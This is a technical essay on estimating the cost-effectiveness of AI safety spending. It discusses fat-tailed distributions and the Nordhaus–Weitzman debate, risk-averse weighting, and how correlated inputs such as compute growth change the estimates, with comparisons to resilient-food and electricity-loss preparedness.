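In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. His later paper distinguishes problems in which the tail makes no difference from those with weak or strong tail dominance. Extreme events matter a lot under weak dominance, but the answer still converges as an analyst includes rarer and rarer events. It never converges under strong dominance, which is the case the dismal theorem describes.

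Nordhaus illustrates the test with building codes. Planners could start with earthquakes that have at least a 1% chance of happening each year, then add rarer ones and see whether the safe distance from a fault keeps changing. The same test on the running example, without caps, gives:

| Results left out | Mean of the remaining values of R |
|---|---|
| Highest 1 in 100 | 1,040 |
| Highest 1 in 1,000 | 2,400 |
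| Highest 1 in 10,000 | 3,600 |
| Highest 1 in 100,000 | 4,400 |
| Highest 1 in 1 million | 4,800 |
| None | 5,100 |

The mean converges slowly, so this is weak tail dominance. With a t distribution for f and no cap, it would never converge.

One of Nordhaus's objections is that a formula in which zero consumption is infinitely bad implies that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact, even 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nobody behaves this way, and assuming the loss is very large but finite removes the infinity. Cost-benefit analysis of AI safety already assumes a finite loss, because V is a number of lives multiplied by a value per life.

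Nordhaus also looked for evidence of how fat the tail is. If falls in consumption follow a power law, the expected value is infinite only when risk aversion exceeds the exponent by more than 1. Using economic data for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007, he estimated an exponent of about 4.2 for declines of at least 15% over ten years. For declines of more than 70%, the exponent was only about 2.4, which means the tail was fatter for the most extreme cases. Even with this lower exponent, the expected value would be infinite only if risk aversion were above 3.4, and Weitzman used 2 as a plausible value.

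This is fair evidence about wars, revolutions and depressions, but weaker evidence about AI, because no country's records include a catastrophe that killed most of its population. Nordhaus himself lists "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that justify paying attention to extreme events.

His most useful point for spending decisions is that the theorem includes no policy, so an infinite expected loss doesn't by itself show that any programme is worth its cost. If no programme can prevent the worst outcomes, they don't affect which programme to fund. In the formula for R, a fat tail in the losses therefore matters only if f is above zero in the worlds where those losses occur.

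Weitzman and Nordhaus also disagreed about how to combine estimates. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. Nordhaus objected that this exaggerates the tail if the studies are separate measurements of the same thing. For example, if one study has 10 observations and another has 10,000, averaging their upper limits for the error gives more than 15 times the figure from pooling the data, which would give the small study almost no weight. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that most climate scientists regard the studies as rival models rather than repeated measurements. Experts' estimates of f also seem closer to rival models, so averaging their distributions would be safer than treating each expert as a new observation that narrows the interval.

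Weitzman's broader answer, repeated in Weitzman (2011), was that his argument did not depend on one mathematical form. He pointed out that climate models can lead to very different policy advice depending on the damage assumed at temperatures nobody has experienced. For AI safety spending, Nordhaus seems right that the mean is finite when V counts only present lives. But Weitzman's warning about arbitrary limits still applies, since the cap on f alone can lower the mean of R from 4,000 to 1,100.

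### Risk-averse weighting

A funder can also keep the whole distribution but give less weight to results that are unlikely. One way is to replace the chance P of doing at least a certain amount of good with a smaller number, P^a:

score = ∫ P(R > x)^a dx

If a is 1, the score is the mean. A higher a reduces the weight of small chances more than that of large ones. A researcher at Rethink Priorities used a Twitter poll to help decide how much risk aversion was reasonable. The poll asked people to choose between saving 10 lives for certain and a chance of saving 1,000. About a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5% before they would gamble, although a 1% chance would also save 10 lives on average.

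A 5% chance counts as 1% when a is about 1.54. The running example then scores about 430, compared with a mean of 5,100. If a is 2, the score is about 130, which is also the average of the lower of two random draws of R. Both scores are well above the government's threshold of 1 and well below the donor's threshold of 2,000.

A separate report by Rethink Priorities (2023) applied several kinds of risk aversion to twelve hypothetical projects, each spending $100 million to reduce existential risk. It counted only people living in the next 120 to 180 years. The table shows three of the projects and the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets. The second column gives the average years of healthy life gained per $1,000, and the last three give approximate scores after weighting for risk aversion.

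| Project | Mean | Averse to achieving nothing or doing harm | Averse to raising the chance of catastrophe | Averse to the worst outcomes for the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 4: 90% chance of an effect, 90% chance that it is good | 188 | 32 | 130 | 25 |
| Scenario 5: 90% chance of an effect, 55% chance that it is good | 200 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| Scenario 9: 20% chance of an effect, 55% chance that it is good | 806 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
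| Against Malaria Foundation | 19 | 16 | 16 | 20 |

Scenarios 4 and 5 have almost the same mean, but a funder who dislikes doing harm would accept Scenario 4 and reject Scenario 5. All seven projects whose effect, if any, had a 45% chance of being harmful scored negative under even slight aversion to doing harm. A funder averse to the worst outcomes for the world would judge existential-risk work more favourably, because preventing extinction removes the outcome they fear most.

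Rethink Priorities used two versions of the rule against achieving nothing or doing harm, and said they gave about the same results. But the results differ for scenario 7, which has a 90% chance of having an effect and a 90% chance that any effect is good. The scenario has a mean of 844, yet it scores about 100 under one version and −16 under the other. A funder who wants to avoid risk therefore has to choose between the versions, and that choice can reverse the decision.

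The twelve projects also provide a check on the running example's mean. With the caps in place, the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.01 percentage points on average, or 0.1 points per $1 billion. The nine projects that the report treats as at least possible average 0.002 to 0.072 points per $1 billion, and the three it calls implausible average 0.55 or more. The running example's average is above the range for the nine possible projects, which suggests that its mean for f is optimistic. At the medians, it achieves 0.001 points per $1 billion, less than the most conservative project.

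*How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving* argues that risk aversion can also justify splitting donations among several charities instead of giving everything to the most promising one, and that a dislike of unknown probabilities can do the same. A donor with either attitude could give some money to the running example and the rest to global health.

### The mean with and without the top 1%

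The simplest response is to report the mean twice, once with all the draws and once without the highest 1%. For the running example, these means are about 5,100 and 1,040. With p and f capped at 100%, they are about 4,000 and 1,000. By comparing them, a reader can see that the donor's decision depends on the highest 1% of draws and the government's does not.

The second figure is a poor basis for a decision because the 1% is arbitrary. Leaving out the highest 0.2% would bring the uncapped mean down to 2,000. An analyst who wants to influence the donor could choose the cut-off that gives the answer they want, so it is better to set the cut-off before running the model.

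Each draw also has to record the expected benefit for one set of inputs. If each draw instead randomly simulates whether the programme prevents a catastrophe, only about 1 draw in 9,600 has any benefit. Those draws are all in the top 1%, so the mean without the top 1% is zero. Almost any programme against a rare disaster would fail this test, even if its effects were known exactly.

Ignoring very small probabilities has a similar weakness. Rethink Priorities has said it plans to keep calculating expected value and to compare it with risk-averse rules. It thinks expected value usually gives the same answer whether or not tiny probabilities are rounded down to zero. In the running example, the programme's chance of preventing a catastrophe is one in a million if the analyst sets p and f to their medians, but about 1 in 9,600 if the analyst averages over them with the caps in place. A donor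 who ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 would give the programme no value using the first figure but would count it using the second.

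## How shared drivers such as compute trends change the interval

Nearly all the calculations so far treat the errors in p, f, V and C as independent, but a single quantity can affect several of these inputs at once. The obvious candidate is growth in compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. Such a shared driver changes the interval for R and can change the mean much more.

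Suppose a fast future and a slow one are equally likely. In the fast one, p is 1.8%, and danger arrives before the programme has finished its research, so f is zero. In the slow one, p is only 0.2%, the research finishes in time, and f is 0.02%. R is then zero in the fast future and 13.6 in the slow one, so it averages 6.8. The averages of p and f are 1% and 0.01%, as in the running example, and using these averages to calculate R gives 34. That figure is too high because the programme works only in the future where there is little risk to remove.

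Now suppose the programme relies on AI systems to do the research, and works only in the fast future. R is then 122 in the fast future and zero in the slow one, and its average is 61. The averages of p and f haven't changed. What has changed is the covariance:

mean of (p × f) = mean of p × mean of f + cov(p, f)

### How compute growth reaches each input

Faster compute growth should raise p, at least if p is the chance of catastrophe by a fixed date, because powerful systems would arrive earlier. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave higher risk estimates under rapid progress, which is some support for this. But in the 2022 survey of 42 people, the ten who expected advanced AI in 2070 or later did not answer significantly differently from the rest, though so small a comparison could easily miss a real difference.

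It is unclear whether having less time before AI becomes dangerous would raise or lower f. Less time means less research, fewer trained people and fewer chances for AI companies to adopt a solution. But if more capable AI systems can do safety research, the same money could buy far more of it. How much more depends on whether people can check the results, and on whether the systems become useful for safety work before they become dangerous.

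The value of a life, V, would probably rise with incomes if AI made the economy grow faster. Lashkari cites studies in which a 1% rise in income raises the value of a statistical life by about 0.5% to 1%. If incomes doubled, a life now worth $10 million would be worth $14 million to $20 million. Under the utility function in Jones's model, doubling consumption would more than quadruple the value of a life. He doesn't include that growth in his baseline, but he sets the top of his range at $15 million partly to allow for benefits of AI such as longer lives.

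C rises if AI companies bid up researchers' pay and the price of scarce chips. It could also fall if growth in chip production makes each unit of compute cheaper. If a programme has a fixed budget of $100 million, though, higher prices would mean less research and a lower f rather than a higher C. An analyst should count the price rise in C or in f, but not both.

### A one-factor model

The simplest way to link the inputs is to give them one common source of variation. Let Z be the driver, measured in standard deviations from its middle value. Then

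ln p = ln(median of p) + b_p × Z + e_p

and the same for f, V and C. Each b, called a loading, is how far the logarithm of that input moves when the driver rises by one standard deviation. Each e is the input's own error, independent of everything else. Adding the logarithms of p, f and V and subtracting that of C gives

variance of ln R = (b_p + b_f + b_V − b_C)² + variances of the four own errors

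The loadings add before squaring, so loadings that push R the same way widen the interval, and loadings that oppose each other narrow it.

Suppose the shared driver accounts for half the variance of ln p and half that of ln f, and doesn't affect V or C. Its loading is √(1.96 / 2) = 0.99 on ln p and √(7.84 / 2) = 1.98 on ln f. The variance it doesn't explain is 0.98 + 3.92 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 5.14. If both loadings are positive, the variance of ln R is (0.99 + 1.98)² + 5.14, or about 14.0, compared with 10.04 under independence. If the driver moves p and f in opposite directions, the variance is (1.98 − 0.99)² + 5.14, or about 6.1. The correlation between ln p and ln f is +0.5 in the first case and −0.5 in the second.

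| | Correlation −0.5 | Independent | Correlation +0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval for R | 0.6 to 2,000 | 0.19 to 6,200 | 0.07 to 16,000 |
| Median of R | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Mean of R | 720 | 5,100 | 36,000 |
| Mean with p and f capped at 100% | 670 | 4,000 | 18,500 |
| Chance that R is below 1 | 8% | 13% | 17% |
| Chance that R exceeds 2,000 | 5% | 10% | 14% |

The median stays the same because Z is as likely to be above its middle value as below it. The mean changes by a factor of 50 across the table, although every input keeps the same distribution. An analyst could therefore get all four distributions right and still get the mean badly wrong.

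The government would fund the programme in every column. The donor with a threshold of 2,000 would refuse it in the first column, and the mean falls to 2,000 at a correlation of only about −0.24.

### How strong the link could be

A correlation of 0.5 in a model may imply an implausible response to compute growth. One way to check is to consider how uncertain compute growth is.

METR, a research organisation, tracks the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, and every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Ten more doublings, roughly a thousandfold increase, would take 2.4 years at the faster rate and 5.4 years at the slower one. Task length measures what AI can do, which bears more directly on p and f than compute does.

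The two rates come from overlapping periods and aren't a confidence interval. If we treat them as one, the speed of progress is uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 either way, which is a log standard deviation of 0.24. For a driver with so little uncertainty to have a loading of 1.98 on f, a 10% change in speed would have to change f by a factor of 2.2, which seems far too large an effect.

A milder assumption is that doubling the speed multiplies p by four and divides f by four. The correlation between ln p and ln f is then only −0.06. The interval for R runs from 0.21 to 5,500, and the mean of R drops to about 4,100. With these numbers, an analyst who ignored the link would make only a small error.

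But nobody knows how many doublings separate today's systems from dangerous ones. Suppose the 90% interval for that number runs from 5 to 20, independently of the speed. The time available then runs from about 1.6 to 8 years, and time becomes a much more uncertain driver than speed alone. If halving the time still quadruples p and quarters f, the correlation reaches −0.24:

| Effect of less time on f | Correlation | 90% interval for R | Mean of R |
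|---|---|---|---|
| Halving the time cuts f to a quarter | −0.24 | 0.31 to 3,700 | 2,000 |
| No effect | 0 | 0.19 to 6,200 | 5,100 |
| Halving the time quadruples f | +0.24 | 0.12 to 9,900 | 13,000 |

The last row applies if AI systems speed up safety research enough to more than make up for the lost time. All the responses in this table are invented, and real ones might be abrupt, as in the two-futures example, rather than smooth. Still, even moderate responses are enough to determine whether the donor should fund the programme, and the donor needs to know both their direction and their size. A study of whether AI can do useful safety research would help establish both.

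### When the driver moves both benefit and cost

If a driver raises V and C together, part of its effect cancels when we divide one by the other. An AI boom might raise both by increasing incomes, which would raise researchers' pay and the value people place on their lives.

When only V and C are uncertain and they are independent, the 90% interval for R runs from 15 to 76. Suppose their logarithms have a correlation of 0.8. The variance of ln(V / C) becomes

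0.18 + 0.06 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.42 × 0.25 = 0.07

and the interval narrows to between 22 and 53. With p and f uncertain as well, the upper limit falls only from 6,200 to about 6,000, because V and C contribute so little to the total.

A shared driver that narrows the interval for the ratio R doesn't narrow the interval for net benefit in the same way. If V and C both double, R stays at 34, but net benefit at the medians doubles from $3.3 billion to $6.6 billion. The ratio can therefore look quite certain while net benefit remains uncertain. This doesn't matter for deciding whether to fund the programme, but someone planning a budget would need to know both.

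### Rank correlation, copulas and tail dependence

The correlations above are between logarithms. A correlation of +0.5 between ln p and ln f corresponds to a correlation of only 0.05 between p and f themselves. Even a log correlation of +1 corresponds to only 0.40, because a few huge values of f dominate the calculation. A log correlation of −1 corresponds to about −0.01, and an analyst who computed that value from a simulation might conclude that the two inputs were unrelated.

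Rank correlation avoids the problem by replacing each input's draws with their positions in sorted order and correlating those positions. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order, so the result is the same on either scale. For the example with +0.5, it is 0.48.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022), in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, used rank correlations between each input and the result to find which inputs mattered most. They explain a score of 0.43 as an association in 43% of samples, but a rank correlation measures how closely the ordering of samples by the input matches their ordering by the result. In the running example, p also has a rank correlation of 0.43 with R, and it accounts for 20% of the variance of ln R.

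To simulate correlated inputs, analysts can use a copula, a function that joins separate distributions into a joint one without altering any of them. The most common kind is the Gaussian copula, and for p and f it works as follows:

1. Draw two independent values, Z and W, from a standard normal curve.
2. Calculate a second, correlated value, ρZ + √(1 − ρ²) × W, where ρ is the chosen correlation.
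3. Convert Z and the correlated value to percentiles.
4. Read off p at the first percentile and f at the second.

If ρ is 0.5 and the computer draws 1.5 for Z and 0.3 for W, the correlated value is 0.75 + 0.87 × 0.3 = 1.01. Z is then at the 93rd percentile and the correlated value at the 84th, which gives a p of 8.2% and an f of 0.17%. With V and C at their medians, R is about 4,700. Since the copula works with percentiles, p and f needn't be lognormal. An analyst could give p a distribution that stops at 100% and keep the same link to f.

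How often two inputs are extreme together depends on the choice of copula as well as on ρ. Tail dependence is the chance that one input is in its top q% when the other is, as q shrinks towards zero. With a Gaussian copula and a ρ of 0.5, f is in its top 1% in 13% of the draws where p is in its top 1%. For the top 0.1%, the figure is 5%, and it keeps falling towards zero as q shrinks. A Gaussian copula therefore assumes that the most extreme values are nearly unrelated, even when the inputs are clearly related in the middle of their ranges.

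A t copula, based on the fat-tailed t distribution instead of the normal curve, doesn't make that assumption. With four degrees of freedom and the same ρ, the figure for the top 1% is about 29%, and it never falls below 25% farther into the tail. Even with a ρ of zero, it levels off at about 8%. Two inputs can therefore be uncorrelated and still tend to be extreme at the same time.

This matters for R because most of its mean comes from rare cases where p and f are both high. Nobody has data on p or f that could distinguish one copula from another, so an analyst would probably do better to ask what would make both extreme. If the answer is that AI takes over AI research, including safety research, the analyst can model that as a separate scenario with its own probability. Readers can dispute that probability more easily than a copula's degrees of freedom.

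### Independence in published models

The Global Priorities Project proposed linking these inputs as early as 2015, in an abstract published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. It outlined a model of what extra money for AI safety achieves. The project reasoned that the best kind of work depends on when human-level AI arrives, how it is built, and whether better systems quickly replace it. Direct work on safety would be best if human-level AI arrived soon, while theory and building up the field would matter more if it were distant. The project planned to combine earlier estimates of timing, new research and expert opinion into one joint probability distribution over the scenarios.

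Several of the models that followed drew their inputs separately. Jones mentions no correlation between his five inputs. Correlation matters most between the size of the risk and the time until it arrives. Suppose danger in five years comes with a 2% risk, and danger in twenty years with a 0.5% risk, with everything else at his baseline. Solving his equation gives optimal spending of about 28.3% and 5.9% of GDP a year, an average of 17.1%. Pairing the values the other way gives 4.7% and 14.5%, an average of 9.6%, even though each input has the same range as before. If the two inputs are independent, the average is 13.4%.

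Like the 8.1% from his simulation, none of these averages is a spending recommendation, but the pairing alone nearly doubles the figure.

The 2022 essay that arrived at a 1.6% risk also mixed different people's answers to its six questions. If pessimists tend to give high answers throughout, mixing removes this correlation. Suppose half the respondents answer 90% to all six questions and the other half answer 10%. Keeping each person's answers together gives a mean risk of 27%, because the pessimists' answers multiply to 53% and the optimists' to almost nothing. Mixing the answers at random gives a mean of 0.5⁶, or 1.6%.

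Real respondents are less consistent than that, so the example exaggerates the effect. Independent draws would be right if respondents' disagreements about each step were unrelated. But when the steps are multiplied and high answers to one step accompany high answers to the others, drawing each answer independently makes the mean too low.

Rethink Priorities warned that correlations missing from its 2023 model could reverse the model's comparisons. For example, it said, AI safety projects might have a massively negative expected value if they were more likely to backfire in futures where humanity colonised space quickly.

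The warning is easy to check with small numbers. By default, a large AI project that has any effect has a 70% chance of helping and a 30% chance of doing harm. Suppose the future is equally likely to be small, with a value of 1, or vast, with a value of 1,000. If the chance of harm is the same in both, the expected effect is 0.4 × 500.5, or about +200. Now suppose the project always helps in the small future, but in the vast one it helps 40% of the time and does harm 60% of the time. The overall chances are still 70% and 30%, but the expected effect is

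0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.6) × 1,000 = −99.5

A reader who saw only the separate distributions could not tell these two projects apart.

Rethink Priorities also noted that inputs can be correlated in an analyst's beliefs without being correlated in the world. For instance, evidence that raised the estimated moral weight of shrimp might also make digital minds seem more plausible, and so raise the estimated population that a future galaxy could hold. The researchers weren't sure they had missed any critical correlation, and thought independence might be the best assumption until somebody proposed a specific one. That is reasonable for most pairs of inputs, but specific correlations between p and f have already been proposed, so analysts modeling AI safety spending should at least report results under both a positive and a negative correlation.

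### Spreading money across several programmes

Funders often support many programmes in the hope that some will succeed when others fail. A shared driver limits how far this can work. If n programmes have results with the same variance s², and each pair has a correlation r, the variance of their average result is

s² × [r + (1 − r) / n]

Averaging across ten uncorrelated programmes cuts the standard deviation to 32% of a single programme's. If the correlation between programmes is 0.25, averaging across ten cuts it only to 57%, and adding more programmes can't bring it below 50%.

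For AI safety, the shared driver might be whether companies have time to adopt anything. Suppose each of ten programmes has a 10% chance of adoption. If the chances are independent, the chance that companies adopt none of them is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that progress is too fast for any adoption, and otherwise each programme independently has a 20% chance. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that companies adopt none of the ten rises to 55%. Even with a hundred programmes, that chance would still be about 50%.

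Funding programmes that respond differently to the driver narrows the interval more than funding more of the same kind. In the two futures described at the start, $100 million could be split equally between quick work that reduces risk only in the fast future and slow work that reduces it only in the slow one. If the share of risk removed is proportional to spending, R is 61 in the fast future and 6.8 in the slow one, an average of 34. Spending everything on the quick work gives 122 and zero, an average of 61.

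A funder who cares only about the mean should therefore choose the quick work, at least until its returns diminish, because the fast future contains nine-tenths of the risk. A funder who wants to avoid achieving nothing might accept the lower average. Applying the Global Priorities Project's advice on timing requires the joint distribution the project proposed, because knowing that danger is equally likely to come soon or late isn't enough to choose between the two kinds of work.

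### Comparing programmes that share inputs

Correlation is a help when a funder wants to know which of two programmes is better, because the inputs they share cancel.

Programme B, as before, has a median f ten times that of the running example. If the errors in the two values of f are independent, B has a 72% chance of being better. If the logarithms of the two values have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the same optimistic person estimated both, the chance rises to 79%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is 97%. Shared errors don't distort this comparison because they make both programmes look too good by similar factors.

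A simulation captures this only if it uses the same draw of p and V for both programmes. Suppose V includes a long future and is uncertain by a factor of 100,000 either way. If an analyst simulated the two programmes separately and paired the results at random, B would be better in only 58% of the pairs. The correct figure is still 72%, because both programmes would protect the same future.

Denkenberger and colleagues avoided this error when they compared AI safety with resilient foods, such as mushrooms and seaweed, that could replace crops if smoke from a nuclear war blocked the sun. They expressed each catastrophe as a percentage loss of humanity's long-term potential, so they did not have to estimate what that potential was worth. One version of their model uses a survey of risk researchers, and the other uses inputs from Sandberg, one of the four authors.

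| Money for resilient foods, compared with AI safety | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
|---|---|---|
| First dollars: ratio of mean cost-effectiveness | 400 | 100 |
| First dollars: chance that foods are better | 98% | 99% |
| 100 millionth dollar: ratio of mean cost-effectiveness | 6 | 4 |
| 100 millionth dollar: chance that foods are better | 84% | 93% |

Sandberg's version gives foods a smaller advantage on average but more confidence that the advantage is real, because its inputs have narrower ranges.

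The AI side of the comparison also gives a rough value of f. It assumes that the field will have about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous AI arrives, and that doubling the field's work would avert between 0.1% and 10% of the bad outcomes. Each new researcher costs $3 million to $10 million over a career and may attract others. At central values, $100 million removes about 0.1% of the risk, ten times the median in the running example. These inputs are also guesses, so the result is weak evidence that the example's f is too low.

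V cancels, but other shared quantities don't. Denkenberger and colleagues treated the two halves of their model as independent, and acknowledged that this amounts to studying two separate universes. But a nuclear war might end the civilisation that would have built advanced AI. They wrote that the halves should depend on each other, but that the links were too complex to model rigorously.

The arrival date of advanced AI is probably the most important shared driver. The paper notes that advanced AI would cut short the usefulness of preparing for a food crisis, either by destroying humanity or by providing much better technology. Yet the preparations stay useful for an average of 20 years in the survey version and roughly 75 years in Sandberg's. If advanced AI arrived in ten years and the benefit of the preparations were proportional to how long they stayed useful, the ratio of their cost-effectiveness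 to that of AI safety, at the 100 millionth dollar, would fall from 6 to 3 in the survey version. In Sandberg's it would fall from 4 to about 0.5, which would make AI safety the more cost-effective of the two.

An early arrival of advanced AI would also affect the AI side of the comparison. The safety field would have fewer than 500 people, so each added researcher would count for more, though this gain would be partly offset because newcomers would have less time to attract others. The reported confidence leaves out an uncertainty large enough to change the answer in one version of the estimate, but this doesn't show that AI safety is the better cause.

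An earlier paper, *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021), has the same kind of link. It compares AI safety with preparing for a collapse of industry after a solar storm, a cyberattack or a nuclear electromagnetic pulse. It notes that such a collapse would significantly delay advanced AI, and that people might even shut off electricity deliberately to stop a rogue system. For the 30 millionth dollar, one version of the model gives preparation an 88% chance of being more cost-effective, and the other gives it about 50%. Accounting for correlation would do little to change the second result, because two lognormal quantities with the same median each have a 50% chance of being larger, whatever the correlation between them.

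Shared drivers also weaken a common test of robustness. In the resilient-foods paper, Denkenberger and colleagues moved inputs to the unfavourable ends of their 90% intervals until AI safety looked better than the first dollars spent on food. This took three inputs in the survey version of the model and five in Sandberg's. If the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are at least that unfavourable is 1 in 8,000, and for five it is 1 in 3.2 million. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the chances rise to about 1 in 200 and 1 in 640.

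Some of the inputs in the survey version are probably correlated, because the same eight people supplied many of them. Four of those people were affiliated with the organisation that promotes resilient foods, and the authors expected them to overstate both the damage from nuclear war and the benefit of preparing for it. A group's optimism about its own work is also a shared driver, and widening each input's interval separately does not account for it.
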